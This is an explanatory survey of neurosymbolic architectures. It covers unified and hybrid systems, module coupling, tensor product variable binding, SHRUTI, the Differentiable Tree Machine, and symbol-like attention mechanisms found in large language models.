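# Unified and Hybrid Neurosymbolic Architectures: How Neural and Symbolic Parts Are Joined

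## Neural networks, symbolic reasoning and the ways of joining them

A neurosymbolic system combines neural networks with symbolic representations or reasoning. A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which adds up weighted numbers from other units and passes on a result. The network learns through a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Symbolic reasoning applies explicit rules to discrete expressions, such as "the valve is open" or "if the valve is open, the tank drains", to derive new expressions. Its best-known products are expert systems, which encode a specialist's knowledge as a long list of if-then rules.

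The two approaches have nearly opposite strengths, and researchers have combined them since the late 1980s. Much of the vocabulary for these combinations dates from the 1990s, when the computer scientist Melanie Hilario divided the field into unified and hybrid systems. In unified systems, neural networks do all the processing. Hybrid systems contain both rules and networks, each in its own form, and either convert one into the other or use them together as modules.

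### One alarm, built twice

A temperature alarm shows why someone would want to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. *Hybrid Neural Systems*, a survey of the field by McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre (1999), gives the rule that the alarm should switch on if the temperature is above 60 and rising, or above 70.

Anyone can read this rule. An engineer can also deduce from it, without running anything, that every reading above 70 will set off the alarm. When the alarm sounds, the condition that was met explains why. If the plant later needs an alarm for a stopped coolant pump, the engineer can add a line without changing the rest.

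The rule does not specifically cover a temperature below 60 that is rising, or one of 65 that is falling. Treating "no rule applies" as "alarm off" would often be right, but it would be badly wrong at 59.9 degrees and climbing by five degrees a minute. A jittery sensor makes "rising" flip between true and false, and a missing reading leaves the condition without a value. McGarry and colleagues trace this brittleness to the requirement that the rules provide in advance for every combination of conditions and values. Ten sensors with three states each allow 59,049 combinations. Engineers called the result the "mesa effect", because an expert system performs well within its area of knowledge but its performance drops sharply at the edge.

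Now suppose that the plant has kept logs, and that someone has marked each moment at which an alarm should have sounded. A network can learn from these. The smallest possible one has a single unit with two inputs, the temperature T and its rate of change r in degrees per minute, and training might produce

z = 0.5 (T − 68) + 1.5 r, alarm strength = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

At 59.9 degrees and rising by five a minute, z is 3.45 and the alarm strength is about 0.97. At 65 degrees and falling by one a minute, z is −3 and the strength is about 0.05. At 65 degrees and rising by two a minute, the strength is 0.82, and a sensor that reads half a degree too low reduces it only to 0.78. Nobody had to write a rule for these cases, and the strength doesn't jump suddenly at 60 degrees.

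But at 72 degrees and falling by three a minute, the same formula gives about 0.08, so the alarm stays off above 70, which breaks the written rule. An engineer can find this error on paper when the network has one unit and two weights. A network with 20 units between its inputs and its output has 81 adjustable numbers, and none of them stands for "above 70". McGarry and colleagues call such processing subsymbolic because the individual units and weights have no conceptual meaning. Because the network's knowledge is spread over many weights, one poor weight rarely spoils an answer, and the network usually gives the right answer for inputs close to its training examples.

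It also makes the network hard to extend or take apart. McGarry and colleagues give the example of a network that recognizes every type of European-built aircraft, from which no one can extract a smaller network for the French ones. To add something new, an engineer has to retrain the network on the old and new examples together or risk "catastrophic interference", in which new learning destroys old. Training may take a long time and may not reach an acceptable solution. Different random starting weights can produce different networks, and designers choose the number of layers and units largely by trial and error.

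McGarry and colleagues compare neural networks and symbolic systems part by part, matching connections to rules, units to premises and conclusions, and weights to rule strengths. They warn against taking the comparison literally, because a unit in a network of this kind does not correspond to any single premise. They also hold that either technique can perform any task the other can, and that the two differ only in how efficiently they do so. The case for combining them is therefore practical.

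Work in a steel mill provides some evidence that joining neural and symbolic models is useful in practice. Alexandre (1999), in *Neurosymbolic Integration for Industrial Applications*, describes two attempts to predict the force that a rolling mill needs, so that operators can set the machine correctly in advance. Engineers from several specialties wrote physical equations relating the force to the parameters of the process. Separately, a team trained a neural network on thousands of measurements, using expert knowledge only to choose the inputs. The network had the lower average error. More usefully, the two models made their large errors on different cases, so each could help where the other was weak.

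### Unified strategies

Hilario worked out her scheme in the mid-1990s. With Lallement and Alexandre, she contributed a paper on unified and hybrid approaches to the 1995 meeting of ESANN, a European conference on neural networks. That year she also gave an overview of strategies at a workshop in Montreal, in a session that LINGUIST List's *Workshop on connectionist-symbolic integration* listed as "Definitions of Approaches". A book chapter followed in 1997.

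Her unified strategies have no separate symbolic module, such as a logic engine or rule interpreter, so neural networks do any symbolic work. The main argument for attempting this is that the human capacity for language and logic rests on the small-scale activity of biological neurons. This is good evidence that some network of neurons can process symbols, but much weaker evidence that an engineer can build one that does so at a reasonable cost.

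Among the unified strategies, Hilario distinguishes neuronal from connectionist symbol processing. The neuronal approach models actual nervous systems, from the single cell upwards, with the aim of building up to reasoning. Alexandre describes a robot controller of this kind, made of several maps of units whose layout and coding follow data from the cortex. It learns by Hebb's principle, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. The robot learned to select actions in an unknown environment. Alexandre calls the model very efficient but gives no figures, and selecting actions falls short of logical deduction.

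Connectionist symbol processing represents and manipulates symbols using only artificial neurons, without aiming for biological realism. This branch has been the more popular one with builders of rule-like systems. Hilario divides it by how a network represents a symbol.

In a localist representation, each symbol has its own unit. SC-NET, a system by Hall and Romaniuk, tends toward this approach. Its cells take the value 1 for true, 0 for false and 0.5 for unknown, and the system adds a new cell when the error on a training example is large enough. Localist networks learn quickly, sometimes from a single exposure, and suffer less from catastrophic interference, but they can be large and fragile. SC-NET can add many cells even for exclusive-or, which has only four input cases, and then needs pruning. An error in a single localist unit may make the whole classification wrong.

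A distributed representation spreads each symbol over many units, and each unit helps represent many symbols. Several networks can share a lexicon in which every symbol is a pattern of numbers. Training adjusts these patterns along with the weights, according to how each symbol relates to the others. Noise does less harm because many units contribute to each answer, but training takes many passes through the examples, and a symbol has no single identifiable location in the network.

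Some designs use both. CONSYDERR, by Ron Sun, has an upper level with one unit per concept and a lower level of "microfeatures", the finer properties that make up a concept. It reasons in a cycle of three phases:

1. Active concepts switch on their microfeatures in the level below.
2. The lower level settles, and links between similar representations spread the activity sideways.
3. Activity flows back up and switches on further concepts, which are the conclusions.

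Suppose that the upper level links "overheated motor" to "shut down" but has no such link for "overheated pump". Given the pump as input, a conventional rule base would reach no conclusion. In CONSYDERR the pump shares most of its microfeatures with the motor, so some activity can still reach "shut down". This directly addresses brittleness, but it brings a risk that rules do not have, since two things may be similar in most respects and differ in the one that matters. The original system also needed people to code the concepts and microfeatures by hand, which is the labour that learning was meant to save. Later work on metaphor gave it a way to learn.

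RUBICON, by Tariq Samad, is closer to an ordinary expert system. Its networks hold rules made of attribute-value pairs ("temperature: high"), and users can add, withdraw or negate clauses. It cannot take real-valued inputs, so it could handle the alarm above only if someone first divided the temperature scale into bands. It also lacks variable binding, the ability to record which item fills which role, so its rules can hardly refer to "any motor" and then keep track of which motor it was.

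### Translation between rules and networks

Hilario divides hybrid strategies, which keep the symbolic and neural forms distinct, into two kinds, translational and functional. McGarry and colleagues call these transformational and modular.

A translational hybrid converts rules into a network, a network into rules, or both. For the alarm, each condition ("above 60", "rising", "above 70") would become a unit. Another unit would join the first two with "and", and the output unit would join that result to the third with "or". Training on the plant's logs would then adjust the weights. A network can also be built from a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests. Each test becomes a unit in the network's first hidden layer and each leaf becomes a unit in the second, so the designer does not have to find a good network size by trial and error. Rule extraction works in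 the opposite direction, analysing a trained network's weights to produce if-then rules that approximate its behaviour.

Such systems often run only a network in the end, but they differ from unified systems because people can put rules in before training and, with some methods, read revised rules out afterwards, then repeat the cycle. McGarry and colleagues acknowledge that a network that has learned a complicated mapping may have no concise description in rules, in which case the extracted rules are simpler and less precise than the network.

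### Four forms of functional cooperation

In a functional hybrid, a working neural network and a working symbolic module cooperate without either being translated. Hilario distinguishes four modes by the role each part plays for the other. The systems below come from the 1999 surveys and illustrate her modes, though their builders did not necessarily use her terms.

In **chainprocessing**, one module prepares or finishes the work of another. A diagnostic system for large motors and fans, which MacIntyre helped to build, starts from vibration measurements. These have far too many dimensions to train a network on directly, so a preprocessing step selects the important parameters using simple heuristics. A neural network then checks for bearing faults, a task that suits it because several faults show the same symptoms. Finally, a rule-based module turns the network's output into a report with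 details of the fault and its trend. Each stage finishes before the next begins, so an error in selecting parameters affects every later stage, and none of them can send the data back.

In **subprocessing**, one module works inside the other, which keeps overall control. Henry Tirri gave an expert system a set of small neural networks, one for each of certain predicates (properties that are true or false of a thing). In the alarm rule, for example, a network could evaluate the predicate "rising" from a noisy temperature trace. Tirri's inference engine tries its ordinary symbolic methods first. If these cannot classify the input, it calls the predicate's network and adds the output to its store of facts as an ordinary symbol. The engine then treats this fact as certain, so valid deductions can lead to a false conclusion. If the system later fails to reach a satisfactory conclusion and the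 fact turns out to be wrong, it retrains that network with the correct label.

In **metaprocessing**, one module monitors or controls the others. The steel mill system eventually took this form. Its developers kept the physical equations and the neural network and added a third predictor based on fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth. They then added two modules to oversee the predictors. A Kohonen map, a type of network that groups similar inputs, estimated how large an error each predictor was likely to make on each new case. A case-based reasoner, which draws on similar past cases, then chose the best combination of predictors. Neural and symbolic techniques appear on both levels of this system, so the controlling module in metaprocessing can be of either kind. CONNCERT, a system for chemical analysis, had a simpler arrangement in which symbolic supervisors oversaw neural networks.

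In **coprocessing**, the modules have equal status. In the simplest version, a network and a rule system read the same data and the designer compares their answers. The alarm rule and the alarm network could run this way, with an operator stepping in when they disagree. Their agreement is informative only if the two tend to fail on different cases, as the first two models appeared to do in the steel mill data. The modules can also divide the work. SCREEN, which analyses spoken language, removes pauses and repeated words symbolically and leaves the harder repair of garbled phrases to neural networks. It is not a pure case of coprocessing, because a symbolic component controls the whole system.

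Large systems tend to mix modes, as the steel mill and SCREEN both do, so the labels are more useful for describing a single connection between two modules than a whole system.

### How closely the modules interact

The modules' roles are a separate matter from how closely they are coupled, and Hilario distinguishes two degrees of coupling, loose and tight. Loosely coupled modules run largely on their own and pass finished results to one another, while tightly coupled modules interact during the computation.

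Larry Medsker had already proposed a finer scale in 1994, running from loosely coupled systems, whose parts communicate through shared files, to tightly coupled and fully integrated ones, which use shared memory. McGarry and colleagues revised it into passive, active and interleaved coupling, which they say correspond only roughly to Medsker's three classes. The mechanism matters because it determines what information a module can receive and when.

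With passive coupling, the first module finishes, writes its results to a file and stops, and the second reads the file. In the alarm example, the network would write "0.82" and the rules would use that number as input. This needs hardly any synchronization, and engineers can replace either part without changing the other. But information normally flows one way, so if the rules establish that someone is testing the heater, the network can't use that fact to revise its answer.

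Active coupling keeps the data in shared memory, where both modules can read and change it during the run. The message about the heater test can now go back to the network, which can revise its estimate before any alarm sounds. McGarry and colleagues name speech understanding and industrial process control as tasks that need this kind of feedback, because conditions change while the system is running. Shared memory is also faster than files, but it requires more care over timing, since a module that reads a value while another is halfway through changing it will use invalid data.

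In interleaved coupling, the neural and symbolic parts interact through individual function calls. A rule engine can call a network while checking one condition, use the answer, and call it again for the next. An outside observer can't tell which part did what. Brian Lees and colleagues' system for forecasting ocean conditions is an example. It takes sensor readings as a new problem and retrieves the most similar past case. It then loads a neural network with parameters from the latest forecast, retrains it on several related cases, and adjusts the result according to how accurate earlier forecasts were. Once real measurements arrive, the system either discards the forecast or saves it as a new case. Symbolic retrieval thus changes the network's parameters, and the trained network becomes material for later retrieval. Interleaved coupling requires a protocol that can handle many kinds of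 command and data format, and faults are presumably harder to locate than in a system whose parts pass files to each other.

The mechanism that connects modules does not always determine their class of coupling. McGarry and colleagues list the vibration analyser as passively coupled, yet they describe its modules as connected by function calls, the hallmark of interleaving. They seem to have classified it by what the modules pass to each other, which is complete results in one direction only. That test is more sensible, and it also works for later systems whose modules exchange things not listed in 1999, such as the error signals by which a network learns.

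Some modes and degrees of coupling suit each other. Modules in a chain can exchange data through files. Subprocessing could in principle use files too, but the engine would have to stop and wait at every condition.

### The verdict of 1999

McGarry and colleagues found that the vast majority of hybrid systems were modular by the end of the decade, mainly because modular systems were powerful and relatively easy to implement. A developer could combine an existing network with an existing rule base without changing how either worked, and could extend the system by adding modules.

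Unified systems had made little difference to real applications. They were complicated to build, could represent only limited knowledge, and mostly did not scale to real problems. Alexandre, who had worked on both approaches, similarly judged the unified approach potentially powerful but less mature, and thought industry could not use it directly unless the aim was to model human behaviour. He also reported that technical staff at the steel plant readily understood a system that combined expert knowledge with estimates from data. He thought this understanding, which benchmarks would not measure, was important for getting such a tool accepted.

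Translational systems came out in between. McGarry and colleagues reported that these systems had good accuracy with small training sets and noisy data, and that some could handle real-world tasks. They regarded rule extraction as one of the most promising techniques, mainly because it offered a way to explain networks' behavior.

The three surveyors based these judgements on published accounts of the systems and did not test them against each other on common tasks. Two of them had built modular systems, MacIntyre the vibration analyser and Wermter SCREEN. Even so, the difference in the number of working applications was large, and Alexandre's agreement adds some support because he was himself committed to the unified approach. The judgement about scale depends most on when it was made, since it concerned small networks whose structure was largely designed by hand.

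Modularity is now so common that Schmid, in *Hybridization Beyond Modularity* (2026), treats it as a universal design principle for complex AI systems and no longer as a special form of hybrid. Hatzilygeroudis and Prentzas argue that some rule-based designs fall outside all the existing categories. The families are still a useful first way to sort later designs, though the training penalties in the second row fit least well.

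| Family | How the parts are joined | Example from the 1990s | Later or more developed designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified | Neural networks do all the processing | CONSYDERR, RUBICON, SC-NET | Tensor product representations, which store symbolic structures in vectors; symbol-like mechanisms that transformers, the networks behind language models, acquire in training |
| Translational hybrid | Rules become a network or shape its training; rules may come back out | Networks built from decision trees | KBANN, which compiles rules into a network; semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks, which turn logical statements into training objectives |
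| Functional hybrid: chainprocessing | One module prepares or finishes the other's work | Vibration analyser | Language models that hand work to solvers and proof checkers |
| Functional hybrid: subprocessing | One module serves inside the other | Tirri's expert system | DeepProbLog, a logic program with neural networks inside it |
| Functional hybrid: metaprocessing | One module monitors or controls the other | Steel mill predictor | A rule-based shield around a learned controller |
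| Functional hybrid: coprocessing | The modules work as equal partners | SCREEN, in part | AlphaGeometry, in which a language model and a deduction engine take turns |

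## Storing symbolic structures in vectors: tensor product representations

RUBICON could not keep track of which motor a rule referred to, and most networks of its time had the same problem. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn based a general argument on this kind of weakness. They concluded that networks of simple units could at best describe the mechanism underlying human thought, and that thought itself operates on structured symbols.

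### The challenge from systematic thought

The argument starts from a property that Fodor and Pylyshyn call systematicity. Any native English speaker who knows how to say that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English by memorizing an enormous phrase book might know only one of these sentences, because one can learn any part of a phrase book without the rest. Native speakers' lack of such gaps makes sense if they build sentences from parts, since the same parts and pattern yield both sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn apply this reasoning to thoughts. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think the reverse, so the mental representations of the two thoughts must consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. They call such a system of representations a language of thought.

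An older argument assumed that people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences. Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, could deny this, since nobody ever understands more than a finite number. The argument from systematicity doesn't need that assumption. Fodor and Pylyshyn were even prepared to bet that systematicity extends to animals, so that any creature able to pick out the picture with the square larger than the triangle could also learn to pick out the one with the triangle larger than the square.

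An obvious remedy is to give a network a separate unit for each pairing of a person with a role, such as "John as agent" (the one who acts) or "the girl as patient" (the one acted on). Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that the units for "John as agent" and "John as patient" would then be no more related to each other than to a unit for "has a handle", so a network could easily contain one of the John units and lack the other.

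This leaves connectionists with a dilemma, which *Systematicity redux* describes. If networks cannot explain systematic thought, they fail as a theory of the mind, but if they explain it by implementing a language of thought, they offer no alternative to that theory. An engineer need not worry about the second problem, and may be happy with a network that implements a symbol system. But the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky also objected on practical grounds that a network that merely implemented a symbolic program would be as brittle as the original, even if it ran faster and tolerated hardware faults.

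Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed a middle position, in work that began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He agreed that networks need representations with parts, but he wanted them to keep their usual way of processing, in which many units satisfy many soft constraints at once, rather than apply rules one after another. Some connectionists thought the effort misguided because a good enough network would learn its own representations. Smolensky answered that the learning methods of the day were too weak for this, and that researchers would still have to explain how a successful network did it. The second answer has held up better than the first, since language models now learn forms of binding in training.

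### Binding by multiplication

The usual method of variable binding in 1990 was to reserve a separate group of units for each role that an item could fill. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, had seven groups of input units, one for each position in a seven-letter window. This method preserves the order of the letters but fixes the number of roles. Smolensky wanted to represent roles, like the items that fill them, as patterns spread over shared units.

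His method represents each filler and each role as a vector, a list of numbers. To bind the two, it multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role. The resulting table of products is their tensor product, written filler ⊗ role. A whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

S = Σ (filler ⊗ role)

We can encode "Ann sees Bob", leaving out the verb for simplicity, with the vectors Ann = (1, 0), Bob = (0, 1), agent = (0.6, 0.8) and patient = (0.8, −0.6). The table below shows the bindings and their sum, with the reversed sentence, "Bob sees Ann", in the last column.

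| | Ann ⊗ agent | Bob ⊗ patient | S, "Ann sees Bob" | "Bob sees Ann" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 0.6, 0.8 | 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| Second row | 0, 0 | 0.8, −0.6 | 0.8, −0.6 | 0.6, 0.8 |

Multiplying S by the agent vector shows who does the seeing. The first row gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, and the second gives 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so the result is (1, 0), which is Ann. Multiplying S by the patient vector gives (0, 1), which is Bob. This step, called unbinding, works because the dot product of each role vector with itself is 1 and the dot product of the two role vectors is 0, so the unwanted binding adds nothing to the result.

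The two sentences have different matrices because multiplying each filler vector by its role vector ties Ann to one role and Bob to the other. If we only added the filler vectors, both sentences would come out as (1, 1), and we couldn't tell who saw whom. Adding the role vectors as well would give (2.4, 1.2) for both.

Unbinding can also recover a role from its filler. Multiplying the Ann vector by S gives (0.6, 0.8), the agent role. If Ann filled both roles, as in "Ann sees Ann", the result would be the sum of the two role vectors.

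The reserved groups of units in NETtalk are a special case of tensor product representations. If agent is (1, 0) and patient is (0, 1), the first column of the matrix holds only the agent and the second only the patient, so each role has its own units, as in NETtalk. Smolensky showed that nearly all earlier ways of representing structures in networks are also special cases of his formula, with roles or fillers that are more or less localist.

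### Did this answer the challenge?

A network can represent both sentences using only vectors for Ann, Bob, agent and patient. "Ann as agent" and "Ann as patient" now share the vector for Ann, but they had no part in common when each had its own unit. To this extent, Smolensky met the demand for constituents.

Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still rejected the solution. He and his allies argued that a part that isn't physically present cannot cause, and so cannot explain, what the system does. A printed sentence about Ann physically contains the word "Ann", and a process can respond to it. But the vector for Ann, (1, 0), does not appear in any row or column of S. A defender can reply that unbinding is an ordinary network computation, so the Ann vector has causal effects as soon as some part of the network carries out the unbinding.

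They also complained that a network need not represent things this way, so its systematic behaviour seems to result from a lucky choice by the designer. But a symbol system need not be systematic either, since its designer can write rules with gaps in them. In *Language of Thought*, Aydede says the dispute centres on the claim that connectionist models can have a combinatorial syntax, and processes sensitive to it, without being classical. The algebra supports the claim that they can have such a syntax. Whether the processes that act on these vectors are systematic depends on the network, and later experiments provide more evidence about that than the philosophical exchange does.

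### Interference and growth

Retrieval is exact in the Ann and Bob example because the role vectors are at right angles. Suppose that patient were (1, 0) instead, which overlaps with agent. Multiplying the new matrix by the agent vector would return (1, 0.6), which is Ann plus 0.6 times Bob. Multiplying it by (0, 1.25) would return only Ann, because that vector gives 1 when multiplied by agent and 0 when multiplied by patient. Smolensky proved that such retrieval vectors exist whenever the roles are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Vectors of two numbers allow only two linearly independent roles, so adding a role for the verb in "Ann sees Bob" requires role vectors of at least three numbers.

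Beyond this limit recall becomes approximate. If the role vectors are random, with N numbers each and length 1, Smolensky calculated that each unwanted filler intrudes with an average strength of about

√(2 / (π(N − 1))).

For N = 100 this is 0.08, so at around 13 bindings the unwanted fillers together would be as strong as the right one. He considered the estimate very conservative, because errors of opposite sign partly cancel. Recall worsens gradually as bindings are added, whereas a network with seven reserved slots can store seven items but cannot store an eighth.

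Storing several sentences together causes another kind of confusion, even with perfect roles. If a network stores "Ann sees Bob" and "Carl sees Dora" by adding their matrices, the total is the same as for "Ann sees Dora" and "Carl sees Bob", because the sum records which filler has which role but not which bindings belong to the same sentence. Smolensky's remedy is to use more specific roles, such as "the one who sees Bob", though this makes the representation more elaborate.

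The most serious drawback of tensor product representations is their size. In "Carl knows that Ann sees Bob", Ann is the agent of the thing known, so her role combines two roles, and binding her to it multiplies three vectors. If each vector has 10 numbers, a simple binding takes 100 numbers, a binding one level down takes 1,000, and one two levels down takes 10,000.

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations avoid this growth. Bader and Hitzler, in *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*, mention them among the codes that represent data of variable size at a fixed length. They compress the table of products to the length of a single vector by adding up its entries along the diagonals. In S, one diagonal gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and the other gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, so "Ann sees Bob" becomes (0, 1.6). "Bob sees Ann" becomes (1.6, 0), so the two sentences still have different vectors.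 Since the result is as long as the original vectors, it can serve as a filler in a larger structure, and nesting no longer adds to the size.

But the addition loses information. To retrieve the agent, the matching operation computes 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 and 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.96. The answer (1.28, 0.96) is only slightly closer to Ann than to Bob, so the system has to compare it with a list of known fillers and take the nearest. Real systems use random vectors with hundreds or thousands of numbers, which makes the noise smaller relative to the right answer, though the noise still increases with every binding.

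Jordan Pollack's recursive autoassociative memory instead trains a network to compress two patterns into one of the same length and then reconstruct both, repeating this step up the tree. This method is also noisy, and Bader and Hitzler report that it can be very hard to tell, while unpacking a tree, whether a pattern is a word or another branch.

### Binding by timing: SHRUTI

SHRUTI, which Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde introduced in 1993, binds fillers to roles by timing instead of multiplication. It is a localist system, with one unit for each person or object and one for each role of each predicate. The units fire rhythmically, and a filler is bound to a role when their units fire at the same moment in each cycle. Shastri and Ajjanagadde designed it to model the quick inferences people make without deliberate thought.

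Bader and Hitzler illustrate binding by synchronous firing with a small set of rules, under which the recipient of a gift owns it and the owner of a thing can sell it. If the network also stores the fact that John gave Josephine a book, a user can ask whether Josephine can sell the book. Josephine's unit then fires in step with the "seller" role, and the book's unit fires in step with "thing sold" at another moment in the cycle. Connections that encode the rules pass Josephine's rhythm to "owner" and then to "recipient", and the book's rhythm to "thing owned" and then to "gift". This pattern matches the stored fact, so the network can answer yes without a pre-existing unit for "Josephine as owner".

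SHRUTI handles only a fragment of first-order logic, the standard logic of objects and their relations. The fragment has no functions, so a rule can include the name Josephine but not an expression such as "the mother of Josephine's mother". Using one rule several times in the same inference is also difficult, because a role unit would have to keep several rhythms separate. The units must also respond to both the timing and the strength of signals, which the usual training methods do not provide for. A 2003 version added learning, but Bader and Hitzler describe its abilities as very basic.

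### The Differentiable Tree Machine

Tensor products have found more use in networks that learn, partly because of another result in Smolensky's paper. Symbolic programs often store expressions as binary trees, in which each node has at most a left and a right branch. A tensor product can store such a tree by treating each position as a role, labelled by the turns that lead to it from the top, with 0 for left and 1 for right. *Terminating Differentiable Tree Experts* (2024) gives the phrase "some sad sheep" as an example:

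T = some ⊗ r₀₀ + sad ⊗ r₁₀₀ + sheep ⊗ r₁₁₀₀

To take the right branch of this tree, a symbolic program would discard "some" and move the other two words up a level. Multiplying the tree's vector by a fixed matrix has the same effect. The matrix turns r₁₀₀ into r₀₀ and r₁₁₀₀ into r₁₀₀, and it turns any role that begins with 0 into zero. Similar matrices take the left branch or join two trees under a new node, and none of these matrices depends on which words are in the tree.

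Soulos, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization*, built a network around these three operations. Smolensky was one of the authors. Their Differentiable Tree Machine converts one tree into another, such as the syntax tree of a sentence into its logical form, by repeating four steps:

1. A transformer layer reads a compressed version of every tree in memory.
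2. It decides how much weight to give each tree as an input and each of the three operations, and it proposes a word for any new node.
3. The fixed matrices carry out all three operations, and the machine blends the results according to the weights.
4. The machine adds the blended tree to memory. The tree it writes in the final step is the output.

A symbolic program has to choose one operation or another, so small adjustments can't gradually improve its choice. Here, training can adjust the weights by small amounts, using errors in the final tree traced back through the matrices. As training goes on, nearly all the weight at each step settles on a single operation and a single tree, so people can read the finished process as a program. In a run of 28 steps, the machine turned a logical form into a passive sentence, which requires the extra words "was" and "by". No single operation was designed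 to insert a word, but the machine had learned to do it by taking the right branch of a node that had none, which produces an empty tree, and then joining empty trees under the new word.

Soulos and colleagues trained the machine on 10,000 artificial examples for each of four tasks. They then tested it separately on new adjectives and on new structures, which had longer strings of adjectives and words in new tree positions. They compared it with a standard transformer, an older sequence network called an LSTM, and a version of each designed for trees. All four comparison networks did almost perfectly on new examples that resembled the training data. The table gives the machine's average accuracy over five runs on the harder tests, alongside that of the best comparison network in each case.

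| Task | New words: tree machine | New words: best other | New structures: tree machine | New structures: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a coded series of left and right branches | 94% | 66% | 93% | 74% |
| Active sentence and logical form | 100% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Passive sentence and logical form | 100% | 0% | 100% | 19% |
| Active or passive sentence to logical form | 100% | 0% | 100% | 10% |

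According to the paper's abstract, the machine scores 100% and the others score less than 30%. This is right for the three language tasks but not for the first task, where the gap is much narrower. All the tasks consist of rearranging trees, which suits the machine well, and none of the comparison networks was a large pretrained language model.

Two further experiments help explain the success. In one, Soulos and colleagues kept the tensor representation but let the network learn its own matrices in place of the three fixed ones. On one of the language tasks, accuracy stayed at 99% for new words but fell to 35% for new structures. The network therefore needed operations that respected the structure as well as a systematic way of storing trees, and in the successful version people had supplied those operations. Fodor and Pylyshyn could therefore fairly call the trained machine an implementation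 of a symbol system. In the other experiment, the network had to make all-or-nothing choices during training, and average accuracy dropped below 10%. The machine seems to need blends of trees, which no classical program contains, to find a program at all.

Its main practical limits are the size of its representations and the requirement that input and output both be trees that use the same vocabulary. The designer has to fix the maximum tree depth in advance, and the number of possible positions roughly doubles with each level, from 31 at depth 4 to 2,047 at depth 10. Most of the machine's adjustable weights are used to compress these large representations for the transformer.

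A successor, the Sparse Differentiable Tree Machine, addresses some of these problems. *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* (2024) describes how it replaces the large matrices with operations on the binary labels of tree positions, so that moving a branch up or down means shifting the digits of its label. This greatly reduces memory use and the number of weights. The new machine can also process ordinary sequences. It learned solutions that generalized to new kinds of input on some tasks but not on others. A transformer still chooses the operations, and it can fail to generalize in the same ways as other transformers.

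## Symbol-like mechanisms learned by transformers

In the Differentiable Tree Machine, a transformer chooses among tree operations that people designed, but the transformers behind large language models have no such operations. Their designers decide how vectors pass from layer to layer, and training on text sets the weights. A language model running without outside tools is therefore today's main candidate for a unified system, and any symbol processing it does is learned.

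A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate vector for each one. Information moves between tokens through attention heads, of which a large model has thousands. Each head computes a query q, a key k and a value v from every token's vector. Leaving out a scaling constant, its output for token i is

output = Σ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, with wᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ),

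where j runs over the tokens up to i and the weights add up to 1. The key determines how much a token contributes and the value determines what it contributes. A head can therefore pick out a token because of which word it is, but copy only information about where it stands. After the last layer, the final token's vector gives a score, called a logit, to every possible next token.

### Inferring a rule from random tokens

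In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave models short patterns such as "iac ilege iac", then "ptest yi ptest", then the incomplete "ks ixe". The right continuation is "ks", because the third token repeats the first, a rule they call ABA. In the contrasting rule, ABB, the third token repeats the second. The tokens are random, so knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. Psychologists had used similar rules in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants process symbols. Llama-3.1 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, gave the right answer 95% of the time after two examples.

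Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of heads do the work:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, act at the third token of each example. They give most weight to the earlier token that matches it and copy that token's position in the example. "Same as the first" amounts to the variable A, and "same as the second" to B.
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, act at the end of the prompt. They collect the variables from the ends of the earlier examples and predict the next one, here A.
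3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, use the predicted variable as a pointer. They find the token that fills the A position in the unfinished example and copy it, which gives "ks".

To test this, the researchers ran a model on two prompts and copied some of its internal activity from one run into the other. They chose pairs like this one:

| | First example | Second example | Unfinished example | Right answer |
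|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA prompt | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB prompt | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

The completed examples end in the same tokens under both rules. If the activity at those tokens encoded only the tokens themselves, copying it from the ABB run into the ABA run would change nothing. If it encoded the variable, copying it should make the model treat "ks ixe" as the start of an ABB pattern and shift towards predicting "ixe". The model did shift towards "ixe". The retrieval heads were identified using a second kind of pair, which kept the rule but swapped the tokens of the unfinished example.

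The effect size is the change in the logit difference between "ixe" and "ks" ("ixe" minus "ks"). Copying the output of a whole layer at one position changed this difference by up to about 1.5 in the test for variables. The strongest single heads reached about 0.5 for symbol abstraction, 1.0 for symbolic induction and 1.2 for retrieval. A change of 0.5 multiplies the odds of "ixe" against "ks" by about 1.6, and a change of 1.2 by about 3.3. Yang and colleagues set their threshold so that chance would produce even one head above it less than 5% of the time. However, if "ks" started four logits ahead, it would remain more likely than "ixe" after any of these changes.

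Disabling attention heads had a larger effect. The model has 5,120 heads, and when the researchers disabled the highest-scoring ones first, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to disable almost all of the low-scoring heads from the same layers to have the same effect.

They repeated the copying experiments on 12 more models. All nine of the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models were nearly perfect with ten examples and had all three kinds of head in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models, from 2019, did poorly and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads. The same three stages appeared when models solved analogies between strings of letters and between words. For the word analogies, however, the heads' scores correlated weakly or negatively with their scores on other tasks. The models seem to use the same strategy across tasks but carry it out with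 partly different heads, whereas a programmer would normally write one routine and reuse it.

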